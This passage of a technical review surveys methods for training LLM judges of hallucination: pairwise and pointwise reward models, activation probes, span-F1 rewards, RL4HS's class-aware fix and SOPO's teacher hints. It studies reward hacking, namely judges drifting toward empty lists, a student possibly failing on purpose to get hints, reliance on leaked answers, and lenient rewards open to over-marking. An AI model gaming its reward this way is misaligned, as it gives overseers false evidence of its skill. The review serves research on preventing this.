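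Cycles seem to be a smaller problem than order effects. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. But few sets met this condition, as few as 117 of 800 for some judges and layouts, so position bias usually made the ranking unreliable even without cycles.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that pairwise comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments. This is plausible for models that are prompted but not trained as judges, because they have no fixed standard for what a score of 7 means, though training can provide one.

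### Pointwise judges trained on pairwise labels

Pairwise labels are easier to collect than grades, so two projects from January 2026 use pairwise labels to train a judge that grades answers one at a time.

#### IRPM

In Song and colleagues' method, Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM), the judge writes four critiques of the better answer in each labeled pair and, separately, four of the worse one, each ending in a score. A critique of the better answer gets a reward of +1 if its score is above the worse answer's mean score, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the worse answer gets +1 if its score is below the better answer's mean.

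Suppose the better answer gets scores of 8, 7, 9 and 5, and the worse one gets 6, 4, 8 and 6. The means are 7.25 and 6. Three of the better answer's scores are above the worse answer's mean, so those critiques get a reward of +1, while the critique that gave a 5 gets −1. For the worse answer, only the critique that gave an 8 gets −1, because its score is above the better answer's mean. GRPO computes advantages within each set of four, so in both sets the three successful critiques get +0.58 and the failed one gets −1.73. If the better answer is labelled "much better", a score must be on the correct side of the other answer's mean by more than one point to get +1.

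Song and colleagues tried a simpler reward that grew with the gap between the scores, as the Bradley–Terry formula suggests, but training collapsed. The reward kept rising as the gap widened, even after the judge had the order right, which drove its scores to the extremes.

The IRPM paper's most useful experiment compares the three forms by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 21,000 human-labeled pairs. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the Bradley–Terry scalar model's accuracy was 71.6%, the pairwise generative judge's 77.7% and the pointwise IRPM judge's 77.1%. The pairwise judge did better on RM-Bench (84.3% to 79.6%) and IRPM did better on JudgeBench (74.6% to 71.1%). These results suggest that writing a critique matters more than whether the judge sees one answer or two. Training an 8-billion-parameter IRPM judge to output only the score also lowered its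 average, from 74.0% to 71.6%.

#### CE-RM

A pointwise judge that makes up its criteria while reading an answer may grade two answers by different standards. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits judging into two steps. The judge first writes criteria from the question alone. It then grades each answer against those criteria, from 0 to 10 in half points, and may adjust the grade for something the criteria missed.

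The idea was first tested without training, by prompting Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model. On RM-Bench, it scored 79.8% when it graded answers directly, 81.5% when it wrote criteria for each answer, and 83.0% when it used one set of criteria for all answers to a question. The benefit was smallest on RewardBench, which has only two answers per question.

The training rewards both writing the criteria and grading with them. For each pair, the judge writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to grade the better answer twice and the worse answer twice. The reward for a set of criteria is the fraction of the four possible score comparisons that the better answer wins. The reward for each evaluation of the better answer is the fraction of the worse answer's two scores that it beats, and the reward for each evaluation of the worse answer is the fraction of the better answer's two scores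 that it falls below. This is a simple form of fine-grained reward because the criteria are rewarded separately, although the only label is still which answer was better.

Hu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on about 5,700 pairs. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of IRPM, the pairwise judge J1 and the scalar model Skywork-Reward.

| Judge | Form | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness |
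|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | Scalar | 93.8 | 67.3 | – | 54.7 |
| J1-Qwen-32B, multitask | Pairwise | 93.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 76.8 |
| IRPM, 8B | Pointwise | 85.7 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| IRPM, 32B | Pointwise | 87.3 | 79.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 |
| IRPM, 32B, mean of 8 scores | Pointwise | 91.2 | 84.8 | 77.7 | 77.3 |
| CE-RM, 4B | Pointwise | 89.0 | 79.8 | 73.7 | 69.7 |
| CE-RM, 4B, mean of 4 scores | Pointwise | 90.0 | 83.2 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

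With one score per answer, the pointwise judges trail J1 on every benchmark except JudgeBench, where J1 had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders. Averaging several sampled scores closes most of the gap, largely by breaking ties. IRPM tied the two answers in 8.2% of cases with one score each, 2.3% with two and 0.47% with eight. The scalar model has the best result on RewardBench, the oldest and easiest of these tests, but is close to chance on PPE Correctness. CE-RM nearly matches an IRPM judge eight times its size, but the two started from different models and used different data, so CE-RM's criteria may not explain its result.

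#### What their scores mean

Both judges grade single answers, but they learn only which of two answers to the same question should score higher. A judge could add two points to every score for an easy question and still receive the same rewards, so, as with Bradley–Terry scores, a 7 has no fixed meaning. Hu and colleagues suggest that future work add a few labels for single answers as anchors.

Criteria written in advance also can't cover every factual error. A judge can decide from the question alone that the weeks in an ultrasound answer must match the passage, but it can't predict that the answer will invent a clinic. In further experiments, Hu and colleagues found that giving the judge tools helped it grade math, code and factuality but made it worse at grading general chat.

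#### Training generators with them

Both teams also used their judges to train generators. Song and colleagues kept the generator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the training questions fixed and changed only the judge. Training with IRPM raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with RRM, a pairwise judge. For each group of eight answers, RRM made 32 comparisons and IRPM gave 8 scores. Averaging four IRPM scores per answer, which also takes 32 judgments, raised accuracy to 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1. With single scores, judging took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for a pairwise judge. But the judges had different training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of grading answers one at a time.

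In a cleaner comparison, Hu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter generator once with CE-RM and once with a similarly trained judge that wrote new criteria for each answer. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the generator's score rose from 66.5 to 77.6 with CE-RM and to 72.1 with the other judge. Another language model assigns these scores. Neither team checked whether the generators made fewer false claims in long answers.

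### Scores that bunch at the extremes

Instead of a written grade, developers can use the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict. This can take any value between 0 and 1, so in principle it has much finer resolution, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RRC* that the values cluster near 0 and 1. They trained a pointwise judge to reason about an answer and then label it, and recorded the probability of the positive label. It was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%. They attribute this to the reasoning often settling the verdict before the judge reaches the label.

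GRPO makes this worse. Suppose seven answers score 0.99 and one scores 0.97. The difference is probably meaningless, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the last answer gets an advantage of −2.65. It would get the same advantage if the other seven scored 1 and it scored 0.

Extreme values aren't necessarily wrong for a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer contains a hallucination, but they don't distinguish an answer with one unsupported detail from one that is mostly invented. They also make doubtful verdicts look certain.

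#### Rewards from rankings

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that generative judges are better at ranking than at scoring, and their method, Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), uses only comparisons. In the first version, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is proportional to its wins. The judge can repeat each comparison, say eight times, and take a majority vote. If the results contain a cycle, a program accepts the most lopsided results first and discards any later ones that contradict them. Without this step, the trained generator's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, was 0.6 points lower with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter one.

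The second version compares each answer with a fixed set of anchors, answers that a reference model wrote in advance. An answer that beats six of eight anchors gets the same reward however good the rest of its group is. This is closer to an absolute standard, but the standard is another model's writing, so if all the anchors contain false claims, an answer can beat every one of them and still be false.

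With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the generator won 35.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 when the reward was the judge's probability. It won 38.7% with rewards from comparisons within the group, 39.4% with anchors, and 41.3% with anchors and eight votes per comparison. With a scalar model trained on the same preferences, it won 33.2%. In a separate test with a smaller judge, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as RRC. The generator won at most 32.8% with that method, against 36.4% with comparisons within the group and 35.8% with anchors, so the gain didn't come just from extra computation.

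It is less clear whether anchors reduce computation. With eight answers and eight anchors, as in the main experiments, the judge makes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs in the group takes only 28. For a group of eight, anchors reduce the number of comparisons only if there are three or fewer of them. The paper still reports a shorter training time with anchors (10.6 hours compared with 13.2), which can't be due to fewer comparisons.

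RRC also doesn't show whether rankings beat good pointwise grades. Its generative baselines used the probability of one word as the reward, instead of written grades like those of IRPM or CE-RM, which can tie but don't depend on such a probability. Its tests covered chat, general knowledge and math, but not faithfulness to a source.

### Reading scores from a model's activations

Generating a critique for every answer takes most of the judging time. A faster option is a probe, a small classifier that computes a probability from a language model's internal activations. The language model only has to process the text, without writing anything.

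Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on science questions, each with a rubric of several criteria. They left a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, or probe, on its activations to estimate whether an answer meets each criterion. The training labels came from GPT-4o and cost about $2.43 for the probe they later used as a reward.

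The 1.7B model's activations held far more information than its written verdicts. On a test that weights met and unmet criteria equally, its written verdicts reached an F1 of 0.443, while the probe on its activations reached 0.835. An 8B model's written verdicts reached 0.609. All three scores measure agreement with GPT-4o.

Xie and colleagues then trained the same generator with different judges, keeping the questions, the training settings and the final grader fixed:

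| Judge used for training | Generator's final score | Judging time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | – |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 2.3 hours |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | – |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 25.0 hours |

The 1.7B probe led to a higher score than the 8B generative judge and took about a tenth of the time to judge. Total training time fell only from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because many judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took as long as before.

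The saving in judging time is more convincing than the gain in quality. The final test had only 100 questions, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.573–0.708 for the probe and 0.523–0.662 for the generative judge). The comparison also favored the probe. GPT-4o supplied the probe's training labels and then graded the final answers, while the 8B judge had no training on those labels and was prompted to give only a verdict. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a probe would beat a judge trained to reason, such as J1. A blind human check favored the probe-trained generator in 72 of 100 cases, but that check compared it with the untrained generator.

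The 8B probe's poor result is another case of bunching. On fixed answers, it agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often than the 1.7B probe did. But in all eight groups the researchers inspected late in training, it gave every answer a reward above 0.95, so GRPO had almost no difference in reward to learn from.

#### Features as Rewards

Probes can also target false claims directly. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a project at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels by extracting claims from Gemma's long answers and checking them with web search, so the probes target factual correctness rather than faithfulness to a supplied document.

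One probe finds the claims in an answer and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and the reward combines these grades with checks on style and relevance. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing those activations.

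The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the trained model producing fewer on its own. Successful corrections and retractions contributed another 13 points. The other 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The full system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose one. Adding the probes and corrections to the original Gemma, without reinforcement learning, reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

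Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on probe rewards for 300 training steps and estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. They also used the probes and Gemma's own written grades to choose from the same 256 candidate corrections for each hallucination. The probes' choices resolved nearly 15 percentage points more hallucinations, so Gemma's activations again contained information that its written grades did not reflect.

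That comparison covers choosing among finished corrections, not training a generator on written grades. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes without the test revealing them. The system also flagged only 56% of the hallucinations, so the rest could not be corrected.

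## Rewarding a judge for marking the unsupported text

A judge that is rewarded only for its verdict can earn full reward through a lucky guess or faulty reasoning. Researchers can make this harder by asking the judge to show where the error is. The judge receives a source document and an answer, and lists the passages of the answer that the document doesn't support. A program compares this list with the passages that human annotators marked, and the reward grows with the overlap.

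The judge writes its reasoning and then the list. For the ultrasound answer from RAGTruth, the list might have one entry, "between 20 and 32 weeks". An empty list means the judge found no hallucination. The program searches the answer for each listed passage to find its position, so the judge has to copy the words exactly.

### The span-F1 reward

In October 2025, Su and colleagues at Apple published RL4HS, which they believe was the first use of reinforcement learning to train a reasoning judge for this task. Their reward is the span-F1 of a single judgment, with one added rule:

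$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{S} = \varnothing \text{ and } S = \varnothing \\ \text{span-F1}(\hat{S}, S) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the set of passages that people marked and $\hat{S}$ is the set that the judge marked. The added rule covers answers in which people marked nothing, where span-F1 would require dividing by zero. The judge then earns 1 if it also marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything.

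Suppose an answer contains one unsupported passage of 20 characters, and the judge writes four judgments of the answer. The table shows each judgment's reward and GRPO advantage. The last column shows what the advantage would be if the reward depended only on the verdict.

| What the judge marks | Precision | Recall | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a verdict-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
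| 30 characters that include the whole passage | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +1.17 | +0.58 |
| 10 characters inside the passage | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.81 | +0.58 |
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.73 |
| A different, supported passage | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 | +0.58 |

The fourth judgment marks the wrong words as unsupported. Its verdict is still correct because the answer does contain a hallucination, so a verdict-only reward would make this judgment more probable, while the span-F1 reward makes it less probable. The span-F1 reward is also higher for the first judgment than for the second.

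When an answer contains no unsupported text, a judgment earns a reward of 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything, whether one word or the whole answer. If three of four judgments mark nothing and the fourth marks something, the advantage is +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth.

Lowering the reward for a correct empty list to 0.5 would have no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change. With rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73.

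### Why judges drift toward empty lists

The reward favors caution. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is clean, and let $q$ be the average span-F1 that the judge gets when it marks something in an answer that does contain a hallucination. Leaving the list empty earns $p$ on average, while marking something earns $(1-p)q$. The empty list is the better bet whenever

$$p > \frac{q}{1+q}$$

With $q = 0.5$, roughly what trained judges achieve, the threshold is one third. A judge that is 60% sure an answer contains a hallucination would still earn more by marking nothing (0.4 compared with 0.3). With a reward for the verdict alone, the threshold would be one half. GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows this difference but doesn't remove it, because attempts to mark a hallucination sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, while an empty list on a clean answer always earns 1.

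The training reward also differs from the test score in a way that hides a judge's failure to mark hallucinations. Su and colleagues' test set for question answering has 715 clean answers and 160 with a hallucination, so a judge that always left the list empty would earn an average reward of 0.82. Its test score would be zero, because the test pools the characters of all answers before computing span-F1, and a correct empty list adds nothing to the score. The reward would be even higher on answers by stronger models. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates for RAGTruth's question-answering part from 51.2% for Llama-2-7B to 4.4% for GPT-4, so the same judge would earn 0.96 on GPT-4's answers.

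GRPO can also give a lucky guess a large advantage, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. When every reward is either right or wrong, the advantage of a right rollout depends only on how many others were right:

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{right}}}}$$

In a group of 16 rollouts, a single correct one gets an advantage of +3.87, even if it was a guess, while each correct rollout in an evenly split group gets +1. The paper's experiments cover math and search agents rather than fact-checking, but a judge can also guess correctly. If an answer has no unsupported text, the judge can return an empty list and be right without reading the source.

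### RL4HS

#### The experiment behind it

Before training, Su and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps a model find unsupported passages. They ran Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B up to 100 times on each RAGTruth answer, with and without written reasoning, and kept the judgment with the highest span-F1. With a single attempt, reasoning made no difference for Qwen2.5-7B and helped Qwen3-8B only a little. As the number of attempts grew, both models came to score much higher with reasoning than without it.

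This matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen judgments that the model already produces sometimes. If one attempt in 50 marks the right words, training can make such attempts more probable. The experiment is weaker evidence that the reasoning was good. The researchers used the human labels to pick the best attempt, so any method that makes the attempts more varied would look better as their number grows, even if some hits were luck.

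#### The drift and the fix

Su and colleagues trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, sampling 16 judgments per answer. They skipped the usual imitation stage because RAGTruth contains no written reasoning to imitate. They also gave extra weight to answers with hallucinations, so that answers with and without hallucinations counted equally.

Even so, the 7-billion-parameter judge drifted toward marking nothing. Before training, empty lists already had higher average advantages than non-empty lists on all three of RAGTruth's tasks. During training with plain GRPO, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell. Su and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

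Their fix, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), multiplies the advantages by a constant $\alpha$ whenever the answer is clean:

$$A_i^{\text{clean}} = \alpha \cdot \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The multiplication comes after the division by the standard deviation, so the division doesn't cancel it. In the clean-answer example, the advantages shrink from +0.58 and −1.73 to +0.29 and −0.87, while those for answers with hallucinations stay the same. The judge therefore learns less from each clean answer. The researchers chose 0.5 using a validation set.

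They also tried lowering the reward for a correct empty list. Dividing by the standard deviation would have canceled out this change, so they used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't do so. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter judge's results as percentages, averaged over the three tasks.

| Training method | Reward for a correct empty list | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, without reasoning | – | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
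| GRPO | 1 | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| GRPO with the class-aware fix (CAPO) | 1 | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 45.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.5 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 49.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.1 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 52.3 |

The drift was mild by the end. GRPO has about the same recall as supervised fine-tuning, and its advantage is entirely in precision. The class-aware fix lowered precision by 2.0 points and raised recall by 3.9. Most of the improvement came from descriptions of businesses, where span-F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4. On summaries, it fell from 51.2 to 50.9.

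Su and colleagues conclude that rescaling the reward can't solve the problem and that GRPO's normalization is crucial, but their results support rescaling more than this suggests. Within Dr. GRPO, halving the reward for a correct empty list raised span-F1 by 1.6 points and recall by 3.6, while lowering precision by 1.9. These changes are almost identical to those from the class-aware fix, which also halves the influence of clean answers. Without rescaling, Dr. GRPO scores about a point below GRPO, but with the reward halved it slightly beats plain GRPO. Su and colleagues also write that a higher reward for empty lists increases recall, but their results show the opposite.

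Dividing by the standard deviation probably doesn't cause the drift. In the same comparison, recall without the division, and with the full reward for empty lists, was 45.8%, lower than the 47.3% under GRPO. The division mainly keeps the most obvious remedy from working.

It's unclear how far the fix generalizes. A later project applied both methods to a 4-billion-parameter model and got nearly the same overall span-F1 (60.4 with the fix and 60.2 without), although the fix again raised recall and lowered precision.

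#### What the scores can be compared with

Either the reasoning or the reinforcement learning could explain the gain over supervised fine-tuning, because the RL4HS judge reasoned before giving its list, while the fine-tuned judge output its list directly. Su and colleagues also didn't compare the RL4HS judge with one trained on verdicts alone, so their results don't show what the span reward adds. Yu and colleagues made that comparison with their HARPO judge, whose span-F1 was 50.4 with the span reward and 44.4 without it.

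At 14 billion parameters, RL4HS reached an average span-F1 of 58.3, compared with 55.4 for supervised fine-tuning. Large general-purpose models did worse than both, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 51.2 and GPT-5 scoring 42.2. GPT-5 found 71% of the characters that people had marked, but people had marked only 30% of the characters it did. Some of this gap probably reflects labeling conventions rather than ability. The prompt asks for hallucinations but doesn't include RAGTruth's labeling rules or specify how much of a sentence to mark, both of which a judge learns from training on the dataset.

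To see whether the skill carries over to new kinds of text, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter judges on two of RAGTruth's tasks and tested them on the third. On every held-out task, the judge did better than general reasoning models such as Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B, which often scored below 40. Su and colleagues say it is competitive with GPT-5 and approaches the judge trained on all three tasks, but they show these results only in a bar chart. The test changes the task but little else, since the same six models wrote the answers for all three tasks and the annotators followed the same rules.

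#### Does the reasoning find the error?

In one example from the paper, a description of a Santa Barbara restaurant says it offers "catering services", which the business record does not support. The untrained model repeated the claim in its reasoning as if the record supported it and left its list of unsupported text empty, while the RL4HS judge marked exactly the words "catering services".

Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge learned genuine, systematic checking. The judge's written reasoning is less convincing, because it calls the catering claim inconsistent with the data without mentioning that the record has no entry for catering, and then suggests a typo or a misinterpretation. The judge marked the right words, but the reward could not favor better reasoning because span-F1 depends only on the final list.

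Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RLSeek*, found that this weakness is common. When reasoning judges marked the wrong text, their reasoning often hadn't quoted the source or checked the claim against it. They trained a judge that has to quote the relevant source passage at every checking step. This improved span detection on RAGTruth and on a second dataset, NewsSum, with little extra reasoning. The improvement makes it more plausible that missing quotations cause some of the errors rather than just accompanying them.

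### SOPO

In *SOPO*, a project at the company Patsnap, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) keep the span-F1 reward but change how the judge explores during training. They argue that the judge learns poorly from the reward alone in difficult cases.

Hard cases often give no training signal because all eight judgments of an answer miss the unsupported passage and earn 0. Sampling more judgments makes it more likely that one will find the passage, but wastes computation on easy answers that the judge gets right every time.

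Short passages cause a different problem, because small differences in where a mark starts and ends change the reward sharply. Suppose the only error in an answer is the number "30", and the judge marks "30 weeks". The mark covers the error, but precision is 2 characters out of 8 and the reward is 0.4. With six extra characters around a 58-character passage, the reward would be 0.95. Because the reward is a single number, it doesn't show whether the judge lost reward for a misplaced boundary, a missed passage or a false alarm.

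Dong and colleagues also found that the reasoning kept getting longer during GRPO training, which makes the judge slower to use.

#### Hints from a teacher

In Socratic Guided Policy Optimization (SOPO), the judge can make several attempts at the same answer during training, with hints from a larger model in between. The judge, or student, is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The larger model, or teacher, is a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters and stays fixed during training.

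After each attempt, a program computes the span-F1, and the exchange ends if it is above 0.6. Dong and colleagues don't require a perfect match because the human labels contain errors that the student shouldn't learn to reproduce. If the score is lower, the student has only a 60% chance of receiving a hint, so that it doesn't come to depend on hints. The student gets at most six attempts, and the average during training was 1.57.

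The teacher sees the source, the student's reasoning and the correct answer, but is told not to reveal that answer. It writes one short paragraph that identifies and explains the earliest error in the student's reasoning, and another that asks a leading question. If the student had accepted the ultrasound answer, for instance, the teacher might point out that the student's second step confuses two recommendations in the passage, then ask which weeks the passage links to the best pictures.

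#### The penalty for extra turns

A student with access to hints could learn to fail on purpose and wait for help. The reward discourages this in two ways. It averages the span-F1 scores $r_t$ of all $k$ attempts, and it takes off 20% for each attempt after the first:

$$R = \max\big(0,\ 1 - 0.2(k-1)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{t=1}^{k} r_t$$

A student that marks nothing at first and then marks everything correctly after one hint has an average of 0.5, which the penalty reduces to 0.4. A student that needs all six attempts gets no reward, no matter how good its last attempt is.

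Even a reduced reward is useful when every other rollout fails. If one of eight rollouts earns 0.4 with the hint and the rest earn 0, its advantage is +2.65. Without the hint, all eight would earn 0 and the student would learn nothing from the group. A drawback is that the update also makes the rollout's failed first attempt more likely, because the whole rollout shares one advantage. First attempts still improved faster than under GRPO or CAPO.

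SOPO applies its penalty before GRPO's normalization, and CAPO applies its factor afterwards. Dong and colleagues call scaling afterwards mathematically unsound, because the advantages in a group may no longer average zero. When they moved their own penalty after normalization, training became unstable at around step 100. The criticism doesn't apply to CAPO. All the rollouts in a group judge the same answer, so CAPO multiplies their advantages by the same number and the average stays at zero. CAPO also has to apply its factor after normalization, which would otherwise cancel it out. Normalization doesn't cancel SOPO's penalty, because that penalty differs between rollouts.

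#### Which hints help

Dong and colleagues trained the same student with several kinds of hint. The table gives the results, in percent, on the whole RAGTruth test set. At test time, every judge worked alone and had one attempt.

| Hints during training | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and question (SOPO) | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| Question only | 62.3 | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| Analysis and question, allowed to reveal the correct facts | 61.7 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
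| Brief instruction, such as to check the numbers again | 60.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 |
| Analysis only | 59.5 | 64.6 | 55.2 |
| None (GRPO) | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 |

By the end of training, hints that could reveal facts produced almost the same reward as the standard hints, but the resulting judge scored 1.7 points lower on the test. Dong and colleagues conclude that the student had learned to rely on leaked information. The result fits the general pattern in the table, where questions help more than statements.

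The finer ordering is less certain. Each row appears to come from one training run, and the full hints beat the question alone by only a point. Analysis without a question also did slightly worse than no hints at all, which is odd because adding the analysis to a question seemed to help. Dong and colleagues defend the analysis with results on very short passages with a logical error, where span-F1 was 0.56 with full hints, 0.40 with questions only and 0.31 with GRPO. But this group is only half a percent of the cases by passage length, which would be about five of the roughly 940 test answers that contain a hallucination.

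The teacher doesn't have to be large. Span-F1 was still 62.2 with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, no bigger than the student. This suggests much of the benefit comes from the teacher's access to the correct answer, which even a small model can turn into a useful question. The choice of student mattered more. SOPO beat GRPO by 3.1 points with the 4-billion-parameter student, by 1.9 with a smaller one, and by only 0.4 with an older 8-billion-parameter model.

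Dong and colleagues also tested whether the student could learn by imitating the teacher. They gave the teacher the correct lists, had it write out the reasoning for 10,000 training answers, and fine-tuned the student on the results. That judge reached a span-F1 of 50.1, well below the judge trained with GRPO without hints.

#### How firm the result is

Over ten runs on the full test set, SOPO's average span-F1 was 63.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 59.5 for a GRPO judge that started from the same checkpoint. All ten runs used one trained judge, so the standard deviation measures how much the judge's sampled outputs vary, not how much the score would change if training were repeated. Dong and colleagues didn't repeat the training because of its cost. They also selected the runs for each method by span-F1, which makes the averages less representative.

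Little of the gain came from extra computation. SOPO's training took about 11% more GPU time than GRPO's, but a version that stopped early to match GRPO's total number of operations still averaged 63.0. Once trained, the SOPO judge also took about half as long to run as the GRPO judge and wrote an average of 751 tokens per answer, compared with 1,250.

The 63.3 isn't directly comparable with the 55.9 for RL4HS. Su and colleagues averaged the scores of the three tasks, while Dong and colleagues pooled the characters of all three, as the official measure does. Dong and colleagues recalculated the RL4HS result by pooling and got 56.9. The two judges also started from different models, and SOPO's student had first learned from selected judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

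### Where the labels come from

Both methods need text in which people have marked the unsupported words. Such labels are scarce and noisy, so some developers create their own examples by inserting errors into correct text.

*From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes HDM-4B-RL, a 4-billion-parameter judge that gives a verdict, lists the faulty sentences, explains the problem and writes a correction. The team produced 18,453 training examples from Wikipedia articles, in part by changing details such as a red rose to a pink one. A larger model then labeled the faulty sentences. The judge's reward has separate terms for the output format, the verdict and the location of the errors.

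The location term is more lenient than span-F1. A listed sentence scores if it contains a faulty sentence or is part of one, and its score is the shorter length divided by the longer. The program adds up these scores and divides by the number of faulty sentences. Sentences listed by mistake don't lower the reward. In an answer with six equally long sentences, one of them false, a judge that lists all six earns the full location reward of 1, whereas span-F1 would give it 0.29. As written, the formula can also exceed 1, because a judge could list two overlapping fragments of the same faulty sentence and score for each.

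The paper doesn't show that the judge exploited this. Its verdicts became more precise and more complete with training. But Liu and colleagues tested how well it located unsupported text with a measure similar to the reward, so excessive marking would not have lowered the score. The judge scored 58.7% on that test, and an untrained model eight times its size scored 64.9%. They don't report a score for the judge before training, so it isn't clear whether the location reward improved location.

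Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave up on a span reward in *Hallucination Self-Play* because their small model can write a false answer but can't reliably identify the words that make it false. Both the generator and the judge start from this model. The generator learns to write hallucinations that are hard to detect, and the judge trains on them. The judge first learns from RAGTruth's human labels to list unsupported passages. It still lists them during reinforcement learning, but its reward then depends only on whether the list is empty, so marking any words in an answer that contains a hallucination earns the full reward.

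## Rewarding a judge for its reasons, sentence by sentence

A judge can mark the right words for the wrong reason and still earn the full span-F1 reward. Some researchers therefore reward the steps or reasons that lead to a verdict. A program can compare a label or a marked passage with a human one, but it can't determine whether an explanation is sound, so these researchers had to substitute a question that is easier to check.

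Earlier judges learned to explain their judgments only by imitating examples. FenCE, a fact-checking judge from 2025, learned through supervised fine-tuning to write a critique of each claim in an answer. This training scores a critique by how closely it matches the examples word for word, so it barely penalizes a fluent critique with one wrong fact.

### TRM: faithfulness first, then correctness

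Ma and colleagues at Tencent trained a judge for answers written from search results. For each sentence of an answer, their Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM) outputs a 0 or 1 for faithfulness to the documents, then a short reason, then a 0 or 1 for factual correctness. They chose this order because models tend to treat the documents as correct, and so confuse "supported" with "true".

In one example, a user asks what a seller owes for refusing to deliver goods. A retrieved document claims that China's E-Commerce Law requires compensation of three to ten times the payment, and the answer repeats this. TRM labels the sentence faithful, then notes that the law sets no such ratio and labels it incorrect, as the human annotator did. Training a judge only to detect unsupported text would not teach it to flag this sentence. In the opposite case, an answer gives the calories in ham sausage without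 a source, and TRM labels it unfaithful but correct because the figure fits common knowledge.

In both cases the judge relies on its memory, which lets it overrule a bad document. If its memory is wrong, it will also overrule a good one.

#### The labels and the reward

The dataset has 2,133 Chinese questions from Tencent's search engine, with 8,648 answers split into 93,322 sentences. Ma and colleagues trained the judge on 1,919 questions and kept the other 214 for testing. Annotators first labeled each sentence as faithful or unfaithful. A different annotator then received that label, looked up the facts on the web and in reference works, and decided whether the sentence was true. This second annotator also wrote a brief reason, starting from the faithfulness label. The judge first learned to imitate the whole sequence, including the reason.

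Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed. For sentence $k$ of answer $i$, the reward is

$$r_{i,k} = c(i,k) + 0.5\, f(i,k)$$

where $c$ scores the judge's correctness label and $f$ its faithfulness label. If each is worth 1 for a match with the human label, a judge earns 1.5 for getting both right, 1 for correctness alone and 0.5 for faithfulness alone. Ma and colleagues added the faithfulness term because the fine-tuned judge was much more likely to get correctness right when it had got faithfulness right. They also gave an extra reward for catching a wrong sentence and an extra penalty for missing one.

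The formula doesn't score the written reason. The judge learns by imitation to write reasons, and reinforcement learning then rewards the labels on either side of the reason. Requiring two correct labels for full reward still limits lucky guesses somewhat.

#### Results as a judge

Ma and colleagues compared TRM with two simpler judges built from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The outcome-supervised judge learned to give each answer one score, and the process-supervised judge learned to give each sentence a correctness label. The last column shows how often each judge identified the worst answer to a question.

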